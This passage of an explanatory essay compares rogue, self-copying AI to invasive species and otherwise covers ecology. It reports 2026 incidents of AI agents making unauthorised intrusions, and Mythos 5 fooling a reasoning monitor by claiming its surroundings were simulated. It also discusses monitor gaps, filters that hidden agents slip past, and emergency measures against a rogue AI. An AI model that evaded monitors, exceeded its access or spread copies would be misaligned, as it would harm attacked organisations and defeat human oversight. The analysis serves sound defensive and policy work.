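Not much stopped these runs from outside. An internal research model ended its own attack when it concluded that the target was real. This may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points. For the rest, Anthropic mainly has evidence about what would have stopped them:

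| Defence, tested afterwards | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably catch the behaviour |
| Cyberattack filters from a released model | Would have blocked all three of the main incidents |
| Filters on autonomous actions in Anthropic's products | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that review reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

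The last monitor failed because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A filter that blocks attacks regardless of the accompanying explanation avoids this weakness, but it will sometimes block legitimate security work.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model took a series of unauthorised actions during the test. The institute reported that human review and good security practice limited the damage, according to a summary by the accountancy body ICAEW.

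### How far good security practice goes

Most AI-assisted attacks in 2026 were more ordinary than the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which involved unusually capable models with their safeguards off. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), an NCSC post, describes what the agency had seen since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups were using agent software designed for security testing, often with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents worked faster than people and searched more thoroughly, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future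 tools might be stealthier.

This is strong evidence against the idea that AI agents meet no resistance, but it covers only attacks that the NCSC knew about, and the NCSC is less likely to know about quiet ones. People were also directing these attacks. An agent that had to find its own targets and pay its own bills might be less capable or more patient.

Good security practice would have helped at Hugging Face, but perhaps not enough. The agents used access keys that users had carelessly left exposed on the internet, a familiar weakness. They also used flaws that nobody had known about, so no fix was available. Defences against an unknown flaw have to limit what an intruder can reach after getting in.

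The larger problem is that many organisations don't follow good practice. Suppose that 90% of machines belong to careful owners who find an intruder after two days on average, and 10% belong to careless owners who take 200 days. Each copy of a self-spreading system starts one new copy every ten days, on a machine chosen at random. Copies then last an average of 21.8 days (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200) and start about 2.2 others each, so the population grows.

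| Careful owners find it after | Careless owners find it after | Average life of a copy | New copies per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 200 days | 21.8 days | 2.2 |
| 1 day | 200 days | 20.9 days | 2.1 |
| 2 days | 20 days | 3.8 days | 0.4 |

Doubling the speed of the careful majority has little effect, but the population dies out if the careless minority improves to 20 days, which is still slow. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a few neglected places account for most of an invader's survival. The NCSC's finding that good practice works can therefore be true for every organisation that follows it, even while the population keeps growing on the machines of those that don't.

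Attackers and defenders are also both getting faster. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. AI helps find such flaws, and each fix that people install removes a way in. But David Chismon, who co-wrote the November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because AI systems that defend networks by themselves are not yet mature enough to rely on.

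The November finding is already slightly dated. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. The NCSC now advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Many organisations take weeks, so they would have to change how they work.

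### Emergency measures

If ordinary defences failed and an AI system had already spread worldwide, a government would have few good options. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice against an imminent, catastrophic threat from an AI.

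The most violent defence is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, which can damage electronics over a wide region. It would also damage the region's power grid, hospitals and water supply. Copies of the AI elsewhere would survive, so a government would have to inflict this damage on much of the world to reach a population that had spread globally.

A worldwide internet shutdown would do less physical harm. It would separate the copies from one another and from new victims, which could push a cooperating population below its critical size. But the internet consists of thousands of separate networks with no single off switch, and copies could keep running while disconnected. People looking for the copies would also lose their own communications. A shutdown would mostly give defenders time, so it would be worthwhile only if they had a way to use that time.

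The third option is specialised AI tools, some of which would compete with the rogue system for computing power. These would lower R, the amount of computing power still available, whereas the other defences raise h, the rate at which people remove copies. In the worked example, the invader without enemies needs R to be at least 4 to keep its population from shrinking. If other programs used enough spare computing power to hold R at 3, each copy's growth rate would be 0.05 × 3 − 0.2 = −0.05, and the population would shrink without anyone having to find the copies.

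This defence works best against an inefficient system. If the invader were half as efficient, its break-even level would be 8, and the competing programs would need to use up much less.

However, the competing programs would have to reach the same machines as the rogue system and stay there when it tried to remove them. Owners might install them voluntarily, but the careless owners who matter most are the least likely to do so. Programs that spread by themselves would reach those owners' machines, but they would also be invaders. As with species released for biological control, people would have to be confident about what the programs would do afterwards.

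RAND has also rehearsed the decisions such an emergency would require. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and the group had to work out what this meant, discuss possible responses and recommend one.

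The Hugging Face incident suggests that the first of these tasks could take days. OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's disclosure the day after it came out, but needed three more days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible, even though it had their records and was free to look at them. A government facing an attack from an unknown source might have neither advantage, and would have to decide whether to treat it as an accident, a crime or an act of war.

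### Working, untested and missing

Disconnecting intruders and shutting down a developer's own models work, at least when people decide to use these measures. Hugging Face and OpenAI both did this in July 2026, but they acted over days while the agents advanced in hours. Revoking credentials works as long as the intruder can't find others. Good security practice has the widest support, but it only helps where organisations apply it.

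The new monitors are promising but largely untested against a live attempt to spread. Anthropic tested its monitors on past incidents, and OpenAI also based its estimate of an earlier warning on past events. Chip tracking could narrow the search for a rogue model, but nobody has used it to find one. Vermeer's emergency options are even further from a real test, and most would be dangerous to try.

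Nobody seems to have the job of looking for unauthorised copies of AI models wherever they run. Security teams search their own networks, developers watch their own servers, and police usually wait for a complaint. A copy that stole a little computing power from each of many careless owners might never cause enough trouble in one place for anyone to investigate. Nobody has counted such copies, if any exist, so nobody can estimate their detection rate.

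The premise that AI meets few countermeasures is therefore false for a model on its developer's servers but could be roughly true for one whose weights have leaked. The developer could stop every copy before the leak, but immediately afterwards could stop only those it still hosted. Preventing a leak is therefore more valuable than any defence that depends on finding the weights later. OpenAI is tightening access to its model weights after agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached credentials for its cloud systems.

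## How defences return and how invaders adapt

Copies of a leaked model would face few countermeasures at first, but people could keep adding more. Introduced species also tend to gain more enemies the longer they stay, so enemy release can wear off. This helps the residents only if it happens before they are gone, and the invader may be changing meanwhile.

### How long enemies take to arrive

A plant changes the soil it grows in, partly by feeding the fungi and worms that attack its roots. If later plants of the same species grow worse there, ecologists call the effect a negative soil feedback. *Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species* (Diez, Dickie and colleagues, 2010) compared plants introduced to New Zealand and found that species that had established longer ago had more negative soil feedbacks. More widespread species also had stronger negative feedbacks,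 which suggests that plants pick up enemies as they spread.

A study of 20 introduced species in the Netherlands found no such link. *Local dominance of exotic plants declines with residence time* suggests that the choice of soil may be one reason. The researchers collected soil from areas where most of the species could grow, not from around the roots of particular populations, so it may have lacked the relevant enemies.

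For some groups, the process takes centuries. *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management* cites a finding that trees introduced to Britain had as many fungal parasites as native trees 300 years after arrival. Sheppard, Brian and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, pooled 240 experiments and found that biotic resistance was weaker against species that had been present for longer, up to about 200 years, and stronger after that. They propose that successful invaders adapt to their new home first, and the native community adapts to them later. The 200-year figure comes from comparing species that arrived at different times, so it doesn't describe the course of any single invasion. The pooled experiments also showed no consistent effect of soil enemies, which makes the New Zealand result look less like a general rule.

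Disease can suppress an invader faster. Japanese stiltgrass reached the United States in the early 1900s and now covers forest floors across the east, but nobody reported a fungal disease on it there until 2001. Stricker and colleagues (2016), in *Emergence and accumulation of novel pathogens suppress an invasive species*, found that several related fungi, some new to science, had since accumulated on the grass. The grass grew better when the researchers suppressed the fungi, so disease had been holding it back. *Non-native Microstegium vimineum populations collapse with fungal leaf spot disease outbreak* (2020) reports that native plants seemed to replace stiltgrass where it declined or disappeared.

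Other evidence on stiltgrass is less encouraging. In a greenhouse experiment, *Emerging fungal pathogen of an invasive grass* found that infection with one of these fungi did not reduce the harm dense stiltgrass did to native plants, at least at low levels of disease. Goss, Kendig and colleagues (2020) write in *Disease in Invasive Plant Populations* that they know of few cases in which a disease keeps an invasive plant in check, although diseases often limit crops.

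Goss and colleagues expect crops to be more vulnerable to disease than invasive plants because crops are so uniform. In the 1960s, US seed companies bred much of their corn from a line that turned out to be susceptible to a fungus, and in 1970 the fungus destroyed 15% of the national crop. Invasive plants usually vary more, grow in scattered patches and leave dormant seeds that can sprout after an epidemic.

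Running copies of one AI model are more like the corn, because they can all fail at once. But stored copies of its weights are like dormant seeds, because anyone who has them can start the model again even after defenders shut down every running copy.

### Garlic mustard's fading toxins

An invader can also become less harmful without any new enemy. Garlic mustard, a European plant that has invaded North American woods, releases toxins that kill soil fungi. Most native plants rely on these fungi for water and nutrients, but garlic mustard doesn't.

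Lankau, Nuzzo and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary limits ameliorate the negative impact of an invasive plant*, compared garlic mustard populations spanning more than 50 years of invasion. They grew seeds from 44 places in a greenhouse. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Over time, an invasive plant loses its toxic edge*, plants from populations more than 30 years old made less toxin than those from populations less than 20 years old. Native trees also grew best in soil that had held plants from the older populations. Genetic evidence suggested that natural selection, rather than chance differences between the founders, was responsible. In separate surveys in Illinois, native plants were recovering where garlic mustard had been present longer.

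Lankau's explanation is that once garlic mustard has driven out most of its competitors, the toxin is no longer worth the resources needed to make it, because a plant surrounded by other garlic mustard gains little from poisoning fungi that its neighbours don't need.

Native species can also adapt to invaders. In a later study by Lankau, described in a 2012 University of Georgia announcement, some populations of clearweed, a native plant, had evolved resistance to garlic mustard, and the garlic mustard seemed to be evolving a response. Lankau thought invaders might become integrated into native communities over centuries. The review *Where Is Garlic Mustard?* finds good evidence that garlic mustard has adapted to different regions, but little that it adapts to conditions within a region.

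This kind of decline would probably not happen to software. Garlic mustard uses resources every season to make its toxin, so plants that make less have more left for growth. An AI system needs almost no resources to store an attack tool it no longer uses.

### Boom and bust

Some invaders become extremely common and then crash, and people sometimes cite this pattern as a reason to leave an invader alone. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer et al., 2017) argues that researchers have rarely defined such crashes carefully and that a common way of measuring them greatly exaggerates how frequent and severe they are.

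The method compares the highest count on record with the lowest count that follows. Suppose a population has no long-term trend but varies between 50 and 150 from year to year. Sooner or later a count of 150 will come before a count of 50, and the method will record a crash of two-thirds. Strayer and colleagues confirmed the problem with simulated data. They also point out that crashes have many causes, so a decline alone is little evidence of why it happened or whether it will last. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often invading populations collapse, so waiting for a collapse is a poor plan.

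### Bringing in an enemy

People can speed up the return of an invader's enemies through biological control. The best-known success was against prickly pear, an American cactus that had overrun about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia by the mid-1920s. The government released a South American moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the cactus, and within about seven years most of the dense stands had collapsed. The cactus and the moth both survive there in low numbers.

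Schwarzländer and colleagues (2018), in *Biological control of weeds*, reviewed releases worldwide up to 2012 and found that about two-thirds of the weeds targeted had come under at least some control. The record against insect pests looks worse. Cock and colleagues (2016), in *Trends in the classical biological control of insect pests by insects*, counted 6,158 introductions of insects up to 2010, of which about 10% achieved satisfactory control. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts weeds and the second counts introductions, several of which may target the same pest. The success rate was about 30% when counted by pest. "Satisfactory control" is also a stricter test than "some control".

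Failed attempts to control an invader can cause harm. In 1977, officials on the Pacific island of Moorea released the rosy wolfsnail, a predator from Florida, to control the giant African snail, which was damaging crops. The wolfsnail preferred the native tree snails and nearly wiped them out within about ten years.

For this reason, before researchers release a candidate enemy, they now test whether it will eat anything besides its target. The competing programs that RAND considered would need similar tests, but there would be much less time to run them. One advantage of software is that its makers can give it an expiry date.

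### Why late detection is expensive

The other deliberate response to an invader is to remove every individual. *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (Rejmánek and Pitcairn, 2002) reviewed 53 weed infestations that Californian officials had tried to eradicate.

| Area infested | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | Usually eradicated |
| 1–100 hectares | About a third eradicated |
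| 101–1,000 hectares | About a quarter eradicated |
| Over 1,000 hectares | Eradication very unlikely with realistic resources |

The cost also rises steeply with area. A weed that starts on a tenth of a hectare and doubles its area every year passes one hectare in the fourth year, 100 hectares in the tenth and 1,000 hectares in the fourteenth. Eradication will probably succeed if a search finds the weed after three years, but after 14 years it is almost certainly too late.

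Early detection is hard because an invader can stay rare for a long time before it spreads. *Unveiling a potential threat to forest ecosystems*, a study of garlic mustard newly arrived in Korea, notes that such lags make it difficult to tell which stage an invasion has reached. A small population may be failing or about to expand.

The same uncertainty would apply to a few unauthorised copies of an AI model. If 50 copies are below the critical size for cooperation, they will probably die out on their own. But defenders who wait to find out will miss the period when the copies are easiest to remove.

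### Evolvable AI

So far, the defenders have done most of the adapting. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels argue that AI systems may soon adapt by Darwinian evolution.

Things can evolve without DNA if they make copies of themselves, the copies differ in ways they pass on, and some of those differences lead to more copies. Müller and colleagues think AI is moving towards meeting all three conditions. Developers already use automated cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and models, and AI agents can increasingly write code and deploy it themselves.

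Which traits evolve depends on who controls the copying. In a breeder scenario, as Müller and colleagues call it, people decide which systems get copied, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, the systems that copy themselves best become common without anyone choosing them. Decades of experiments with simple self-copying programs show what tends to evolve when nobody chooses. In Tierra, for example, programs competed for memory and processing time inside a sealed computer, and some evolved into parasites that used other programs to reproduce.

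An evolved AI system could harm people without being cleverer than they are. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of far more complex animals. Like the invasion argument, this evolutionary argument does not require the newcomer to be superior in general.

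The most important claim for defenders is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 100,000 self-copying agents are running, and 100 of them happen to have a trait that hides them from a filter. If the filter removes 99% of the others, 999 of those remain, and the hidden agents' share of the population rises from 0.1% to about 9%.

| | Ordinary agents | Hidden agents | Share hidden |
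|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| After one round | 999 | 100 | 9% |
| After two rounds | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The filter was still worth using because it removed almost 99.9% of the population. But if the survivors multiply again, the filter will hardly affect their descendants. A filter that removed only half of the ordinary agents each round would take about ten rounds to make the hidden ones a majority, so stronger control that leaves survivors speeds up this shift.

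Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people penalise AI systems that serve their own ends. If the penalty is large enough, compliant systems spread instead. It has to be larger when people misjudge which systems are which, because some self-serving systems then escape the penalty and some compliant ones receive it. However, no penalty works on systems that only appear compliant when tested, or on those that copy themselves where people have no control, because neither kind incurs it.

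Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, central control over the copying of AI systems, and regulators to treat variants of a model as genetic material. Farmers, whose control over insects is imperfect, slow the spread of resistance by planting ordinary corn beside corn that makes its own insecticide. Insects with no resistance survive on the ordinary corn and breed with the resistant ones. This method is little help against software, which reproduces without mating.

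### Boudry's reply

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is real but further off. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that today's AI systems are domesticated, because companies and customers choose which ones survive and mostly choose obedient and helpful ones. He had made this case earlier with the philosopher Simon Friederich, and later published a short version as a commentary in the same journal as *Evolvable AI*.

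Much of the dispute is over whether domestication will last. Müller and colleagues object that farmers bred cattle for milk and corn for larger cobs, neither of which makes a species harder to control. Developers are selecting AI systems for cognitive ability, which might make them harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades and now far surpass the best human players, yet they have not become harder to control.

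The chess example is weaker than it looks because a chess program can affect its own survival only by playing well. An agent that can write code, open accounts and start servers has other ways to do so, and growing ability could therefore make much more difference to whether it survives.

Müller and colleagues also point out that nobody controls AI centrally. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and some people will select for evasion or attack. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless people with different tastes bred dogs and medieval crops. A criminal who breeds AI for fraud is likewise selecting for what the criminal wants, so Boudry attributes the harm to human purposes rather than blind evolution.

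That is a fair point about who is to blame, but it is less reassuring about what might escape. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails after generations in the wild, because they descend from animals that people tamed. By the same reasoning, an AI system that escaped from a helpful line might stay fairly docile, while one from a criminal's line would already be good at avoiding detection.

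*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding itself can go wrong. People can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests may never trigger a rare but catastrophic failure. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. It argues that because the worst outcome is so bad, people should act before they are certain.

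In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour, without knowing any genetics. He distrusts general appeals to precaution, which have delayed useful technologies such as nuclear power. He also denies that present models deceive people in the evolutionary sense, since deceiving someone does not help a model leave more copies.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, and he expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. The two sides now disagree mostly about how soon that will happen. The copying experiments are evidence against the view that copying is the hard part, but they don't show selection over many generations, and no known AI population is evolving on its own outside a laboratory.

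Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to make the question testable. They would check a system of agents for five properties:

- it can start new instances by itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances
- these can change
- something favours some versions over others
- the agents can reach outside resources, such as cloud servers.

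The agents that attacked Hugging Face had outside access, and later agents inherited key material from earlier ones, but OpenAI's staff started every new batch. The agents therefore lacked the first property. Rana and Singh's proposed rules would restrict that property most tightly, by forbidding agents to acquire cloud servers or deploy themselves without supervision.

### An experiment with two markets

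In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how selection changes a population of AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents tried the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. They all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

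Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, there was no penalty for wrong answers, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers' program then picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt to create a replacement. In a third, neutral condition, the program removed and copied agents at random.

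The agents had no access to the rules, no feedback and no memory, so they couldn't plan. The model that rewrote the prompts had no access to the rules either.

| | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both markets | 37% | About 310 | 1.2 |
| End, errors cost money | 94% | 443 | 2.1 |
| End, tokens cost money | 10% | 160 | 0.6 |
| End, neutral condition | 67% | 383 | 1.7 |

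Each figure for the markets and the neutral condition is an average of ten runs. Where tokens cost money, the surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The model does this kind of arithmetic much better when it writes out its working, so agents that saved tokens also made more mistakes, even though nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. The neutral condition helps to rule out the possibility that repeated rewriting alone makes prompts worse, because accuracy there tended to rise, although the change was not statistically significant.

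The last column gives a small, direct example of less efficient competitors taking over. In the market that charged for tokens, the winners produced about half as many correct answers per token as the original agents did. They won because customers paid the same for wrong answers as for correct ones, so producing correct answers efficiently didn't help an agent survive. The winners were still mostly losing money, earning 100 per round and spending 160 on average, but they went bankrupt more slowly than the rest.

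Selection also worked quickly. In eight of the ten runs of that market, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

The experiment was deliberately simple. It used one model and one kind of problem, and the agents did not copy themselves. People wrote the payment rules, so Boudry could call this domestication with a badly chosen goal. But nobody chose the useless calculators, and a firm that automatically kept its cheapest AI agents without checking their work could get a similar result. The obvious remedy is to check the answers, if that doesn't cost too much.

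### The invader's clock and the defenders' clock

Boudry expects feral AI to lead to an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Some viruses alter their code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up before a virus reached every computer. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is less reassuring when the attacker can live on something else, as the snakes on Guam did.

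How such a race goes depends on how fast the invader multiplies and how fast defenders produce new fixes. Suppose each fix removes all but a share s of the copies, and the survivors double in number every d days. They return to their old numbers after

d × log₂(1/s) days

The population shrinks from round to round if the next fix arrives sooner than that, and grows if it arrives later. The table uses an assumed doubling time of five days.

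| Copies that a fix removes | Doublings needed to recover | Days until the next fix is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 17 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 33 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 50 |

Defenders' speed matters more than the thoroughness of their fixes. Raising a fix from 99% to 99.9% effective gives defenders about 17 more days against a population that doubles every five days, but a population that doubled every day would recover from even the better fix in ten days. If the first fix takes 30 days to arrive, the slower population would grow 64-fold, and the faster one would run out of machines before then.

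People defending against an AI can distribute a fix quickly and prepare for attacks that haven't happened yet, and no ecosystem can do either. A resistant clearweed plant can pass its resistance only to its descendants, so resistance spreads over generations. A software company can send a fix to every customer the same day, though careless owners may not install it.

The invader's software can also change faster than any organism. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three ways AI systems might evolve. In Darwinian evolution, better variants replace worse ones. In Lamarckian evolution, later systems inherit what earlier ones learned, which animals can't do through their genes. In agent-directed evolution, the agents decide where to look for improvements. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) adds that an AI system could find useful code online and add it to its own,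 much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

Defensive software can change in all of these ways too, so the greater speed doesn't automatically favour the invader. But the history of computer viruses is a weaker guide than Boudry suggests, because people wrote those viruses and needed time to write the next version. If an AI system can rewrite itself within hours of encountering a new defence, defenders who need a meeting to approve each fix will fall behind even if their fixes are excellent. They could let their own AI systems deploy fixes without approval, but then a mistaken fix would also reach everyone within hours.

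## How far displacement goes

An invader that outpaces every new defence may still leave the incumbents alive. They may keep roughly their old numbers, become rarer, disappear from some places or go extinct. The last three count as displacement, but only extinction is permanent.

The same invader can also do very different amounts of damage in different places. The sea walnut, a comb jelly that eats plankton, contributed to a collapse of anchovies in the Black Sea but not in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023, *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for IPBES).

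### What the 60 percent figure counts

Invasive species have contributed to 60% of recorded animal and plant extinctions worldwide, according to Roy and colleagues. They were the only recorded cause of 16% of extinctions and acted alongside other causes, such as hunting or habitat loss, in another 44%. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) note in *The impacts of biological invasions* that an invader's effects are hard to separate from those of habitat change, pollution and climate change.

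Invaders can also help one another. In Hawaii, introduced pigs damage the forest in ways that let introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carry malaria and pox to native birds, as *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* explains.

*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports lower figures, with invaders listed as a cause for 261 of 782 extinct animal species (33%) and 39 of 153 extinct plant species (25%). The results evidently depend a good deal on which extinctions and causes researchers include.

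The figures above don't measure how often invasions lead to extinction. More than 37,000 introduced species have established populations outside their native ranges, and Roy and colleagues found that at least 218, about 0.6%, had caused documented local extinctions. The true share is probably higher, because nobody has studied the effects of most introduced species.

### Why predators eliminate more species than competitors do

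Competition accounts for 24% of the recorded harm to native species in the IPBES assessment, and predation for 18%. Yet *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive a native species extinct.

Doherty and colleagues (2016) counted the species harmed by introduced predatory mammals such as cats, rats and foxes. Their article in The Conversation, *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, links these predators to 142 extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles, or 58% of recent extinctions in those groups. Cats contributed to 63 of these extinctions and rodents to 75. The predators threaten another 596 species.

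These numbers rest mainly on observation, because few researchers have run experiments. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* questions how well the evidence supports blaming the two predators for the loss of Australian mammals. Woinarski, Legge and colleagues, including Doherty, maintain in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) that controlling introduced predators remains essential in Australia. The evidence is clearer for some islands. In the Galápagos, the black rat is the only documented cause of the extinction of two species of rice rat.

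A predator can eliminate its prey if it can keep hunting them after they become rare. If an island has 10,000 birds and a competitor takes 95% of their habitat but can't live in the rest, about 500 birds can survive there. A predator that hunts everywhere and can live on other food, as the snakes on Guam could, might instead shrink the population by 20% a year. The last bird would die after a little over 40 years. If the predator ate only these birds, it might starve before it found them all.

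A disease that persists in another host can also kill a species' last members, but large populations often include some survivors. Chestnut blight, a fungus from Asia, killed billions of American chestnut trees in the first half of the twentieth century. The species survives mostly as sprouts from old roots. The fungus usually kills the sprouts before they grow large, so the forests have lost nearly everything the species used to provide.

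Resident species are most at risk in small, enclosed places. Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of known bird, mammal, amphibian and reptile extinctions since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. Island species often have small populations, little experience of predators and no way to escape. Lakes confine fish in the same way. Khan, in *Through the lens of a glass house*, quotes a comment in *Nature* that invaders are not a major extinction threat to most species in most environments, and that the main exceptions are predators and diseases on islands and in lakes.

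Islands also offer the best chance of reversing the damage. People have tried to eradicate invasive mammals from islands more than 1,200 times, with an average success rate of 85%. Native species have recovered afterwards, though a species can recover only if some of its members are still alive.

### Many new plants, few lost ones

Introduced plants have rarely done anything comparable. In 2008 the biologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines examined islands that had gained many plant species. The New York Times (2008) reports their figures for New Zealand, where 2,069 introduced plants grew wild, outnumbering native species, but only three native plants were documented as extinct.

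However, the number of species can rise while most native species decline. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (Downey and Richardson, 2016) therefore divides the path to extinction into six thresholds.

| Threshold | What has happened | Evidence that introduced plants cause it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses exceed gains, so a population shrinks | Strong |
| 2 | Some sites have no living plants, only seeds | Strong |
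| 3 | Some populations are gone, including their seeds | Weaker |
| 4 | No living plants remain anywhere, only seeds | Possible if several invaders combine |
| 5 | The species survives only in gardens or seed stores | No case due to introduced plants alone |
| 6 | The species is extinct | No case due to introduced plants alone |

In a study of an invasive clematis vine in New Zealand, 24% of the native plant species disappeared from the study area over 26 years of invasion. The losses included 37% of the non-woody species but none of the tall trees.

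To eliminate a species altogether, an invader has to harm it everywhere it lives. Downey and Richardson think a single invader is unlikely to do this to a widespread native species, although several invaders could do it together by occupying different parts of the native's range.

### Extinctions that may still be coming

Richardson's main explanation for the lack of clear cases is that plant invasions "have not been around long enough" (quoted in Scientific American's *How Invasive Species (Slowly) Push Plants Toward Extinction*). Ecologists use the term extinction debt for losses that an invasion has made inevitable but that haven't happened yet. Downey and Richardson write that these losses could take several hundred years to occur.

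Suppose an invading grass confines a native plant to 20 patches, and each patch has a 1% chance of dying out in any year. If seeds can no longer travel between patches, the plant can't return to a patch where it has died out. On average, half the patches would be gone after 69 years, and the last would disappear after about 360. Ecologists surveying the area 30 years after the invasion would still find the plant in about 15 patches, and could easily mistake this for coexistence.

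The delay is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because stable coexistence would also produce a long period without extinctions. Researchers can distinguish delayed extinction from coexistence by checking whether the native species increases when it is rare, which is the formal test for displacement. In the California seed-sowing experiment, the native grasses did. An extinction debt is therefore a good reason to watch declining species, but not to assume that every native plant in an invaded area will die out.

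Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, show how competition alone could eliminate residents. In their model, stronger competitors take sites from weaker ones, which survive by reaching vacant sites faster. In slightly simplified notation, the share of sites that a species holds, p, changes at the rate

(cp + s)(1 − P − p) − (m + L)p

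Here c is how fast the species colonises new sites, s is the extra seed that people supply, and m is the species' loss rate. P is the share of sites that stronger competitors hold, and L is the rate at which they take over the species' sites.

An invader with a colonization rate (c) of 0.125 can coexist with a native that is a weaker competitor but has a c of 0.2. If both have a loss rate of 0.10 and no seed arrives from outside, the invader holds 20% of the sites and the native 17.5%. If the invader escapes its enemies and its loss rate falls to 0.05, its share rises to 60%. When the native is rare, it then gains 0.08 sites for each one it holds (0.2 × 0.4) but loses 0.175 (0.10 + 0.125 × 0.6), so it dies out.

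Supplying seed can have the same effect. In a simulation of 20 species, Catford and colleagues gave the tenth-best competitor a steady supply of extra seed. Depending on how much they added, three, five or seven of the ten weaker species eventually died out.

The model probably overstates the danger, because it assumes a stronger competitor can take any site from a weaker one. Real resident species often have some habitat the invader can't use. But commercial AI could have both advantages in the model, since customers keep paying for more of it and developers protect it from many losses. An incumbent that survives by moving quickly into new lines of work could then run out of openings.

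An Old World species of cocklebur, a common weed, has almost disappeared from its native range, possibly because a related American species outcompeted it. In the two-year garden experiment in *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale L*, the American species reduced the growth and fruiting of the Old World one. This shows that the newcomer can harm the native, but other causes, such as interbreeding or habitat loss, may also have contributed to the decline.

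### Which kind of invader would an AI system be?

| What the AI system does | Closest counterpart | Worst likely outcome if the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| Competes for jobs and income | A plant that needs some of the same resources | Some occupations disappear, but the people in them survive |
| Uses land or electricity that people need | A plant that takes a resource its neighbours can't do without | Severe hardship, unless people keep a share |
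| Attacks people or institutions | A predator or disease | Elimination of victims that have no refuge |

An AI system that takes over translation may leave a few human translators, much as the blight left chestnut sprouts. The others could turn to different work, savings or public support, but this refuge would shrink if AI systems took over many occupations at once.

Land and electricity are different because people can't replace them. If the owners of a data centre will pay 30 cents for a kilowatt-hour and a household can afford only 20, the data centre gets the power when supplies run short. This can happen even if the AI system produces very little per kilowatt-hour, as long as its owners have enough money. A government could prevent it by giving households first claim on electricity, a protection that grasses never have.

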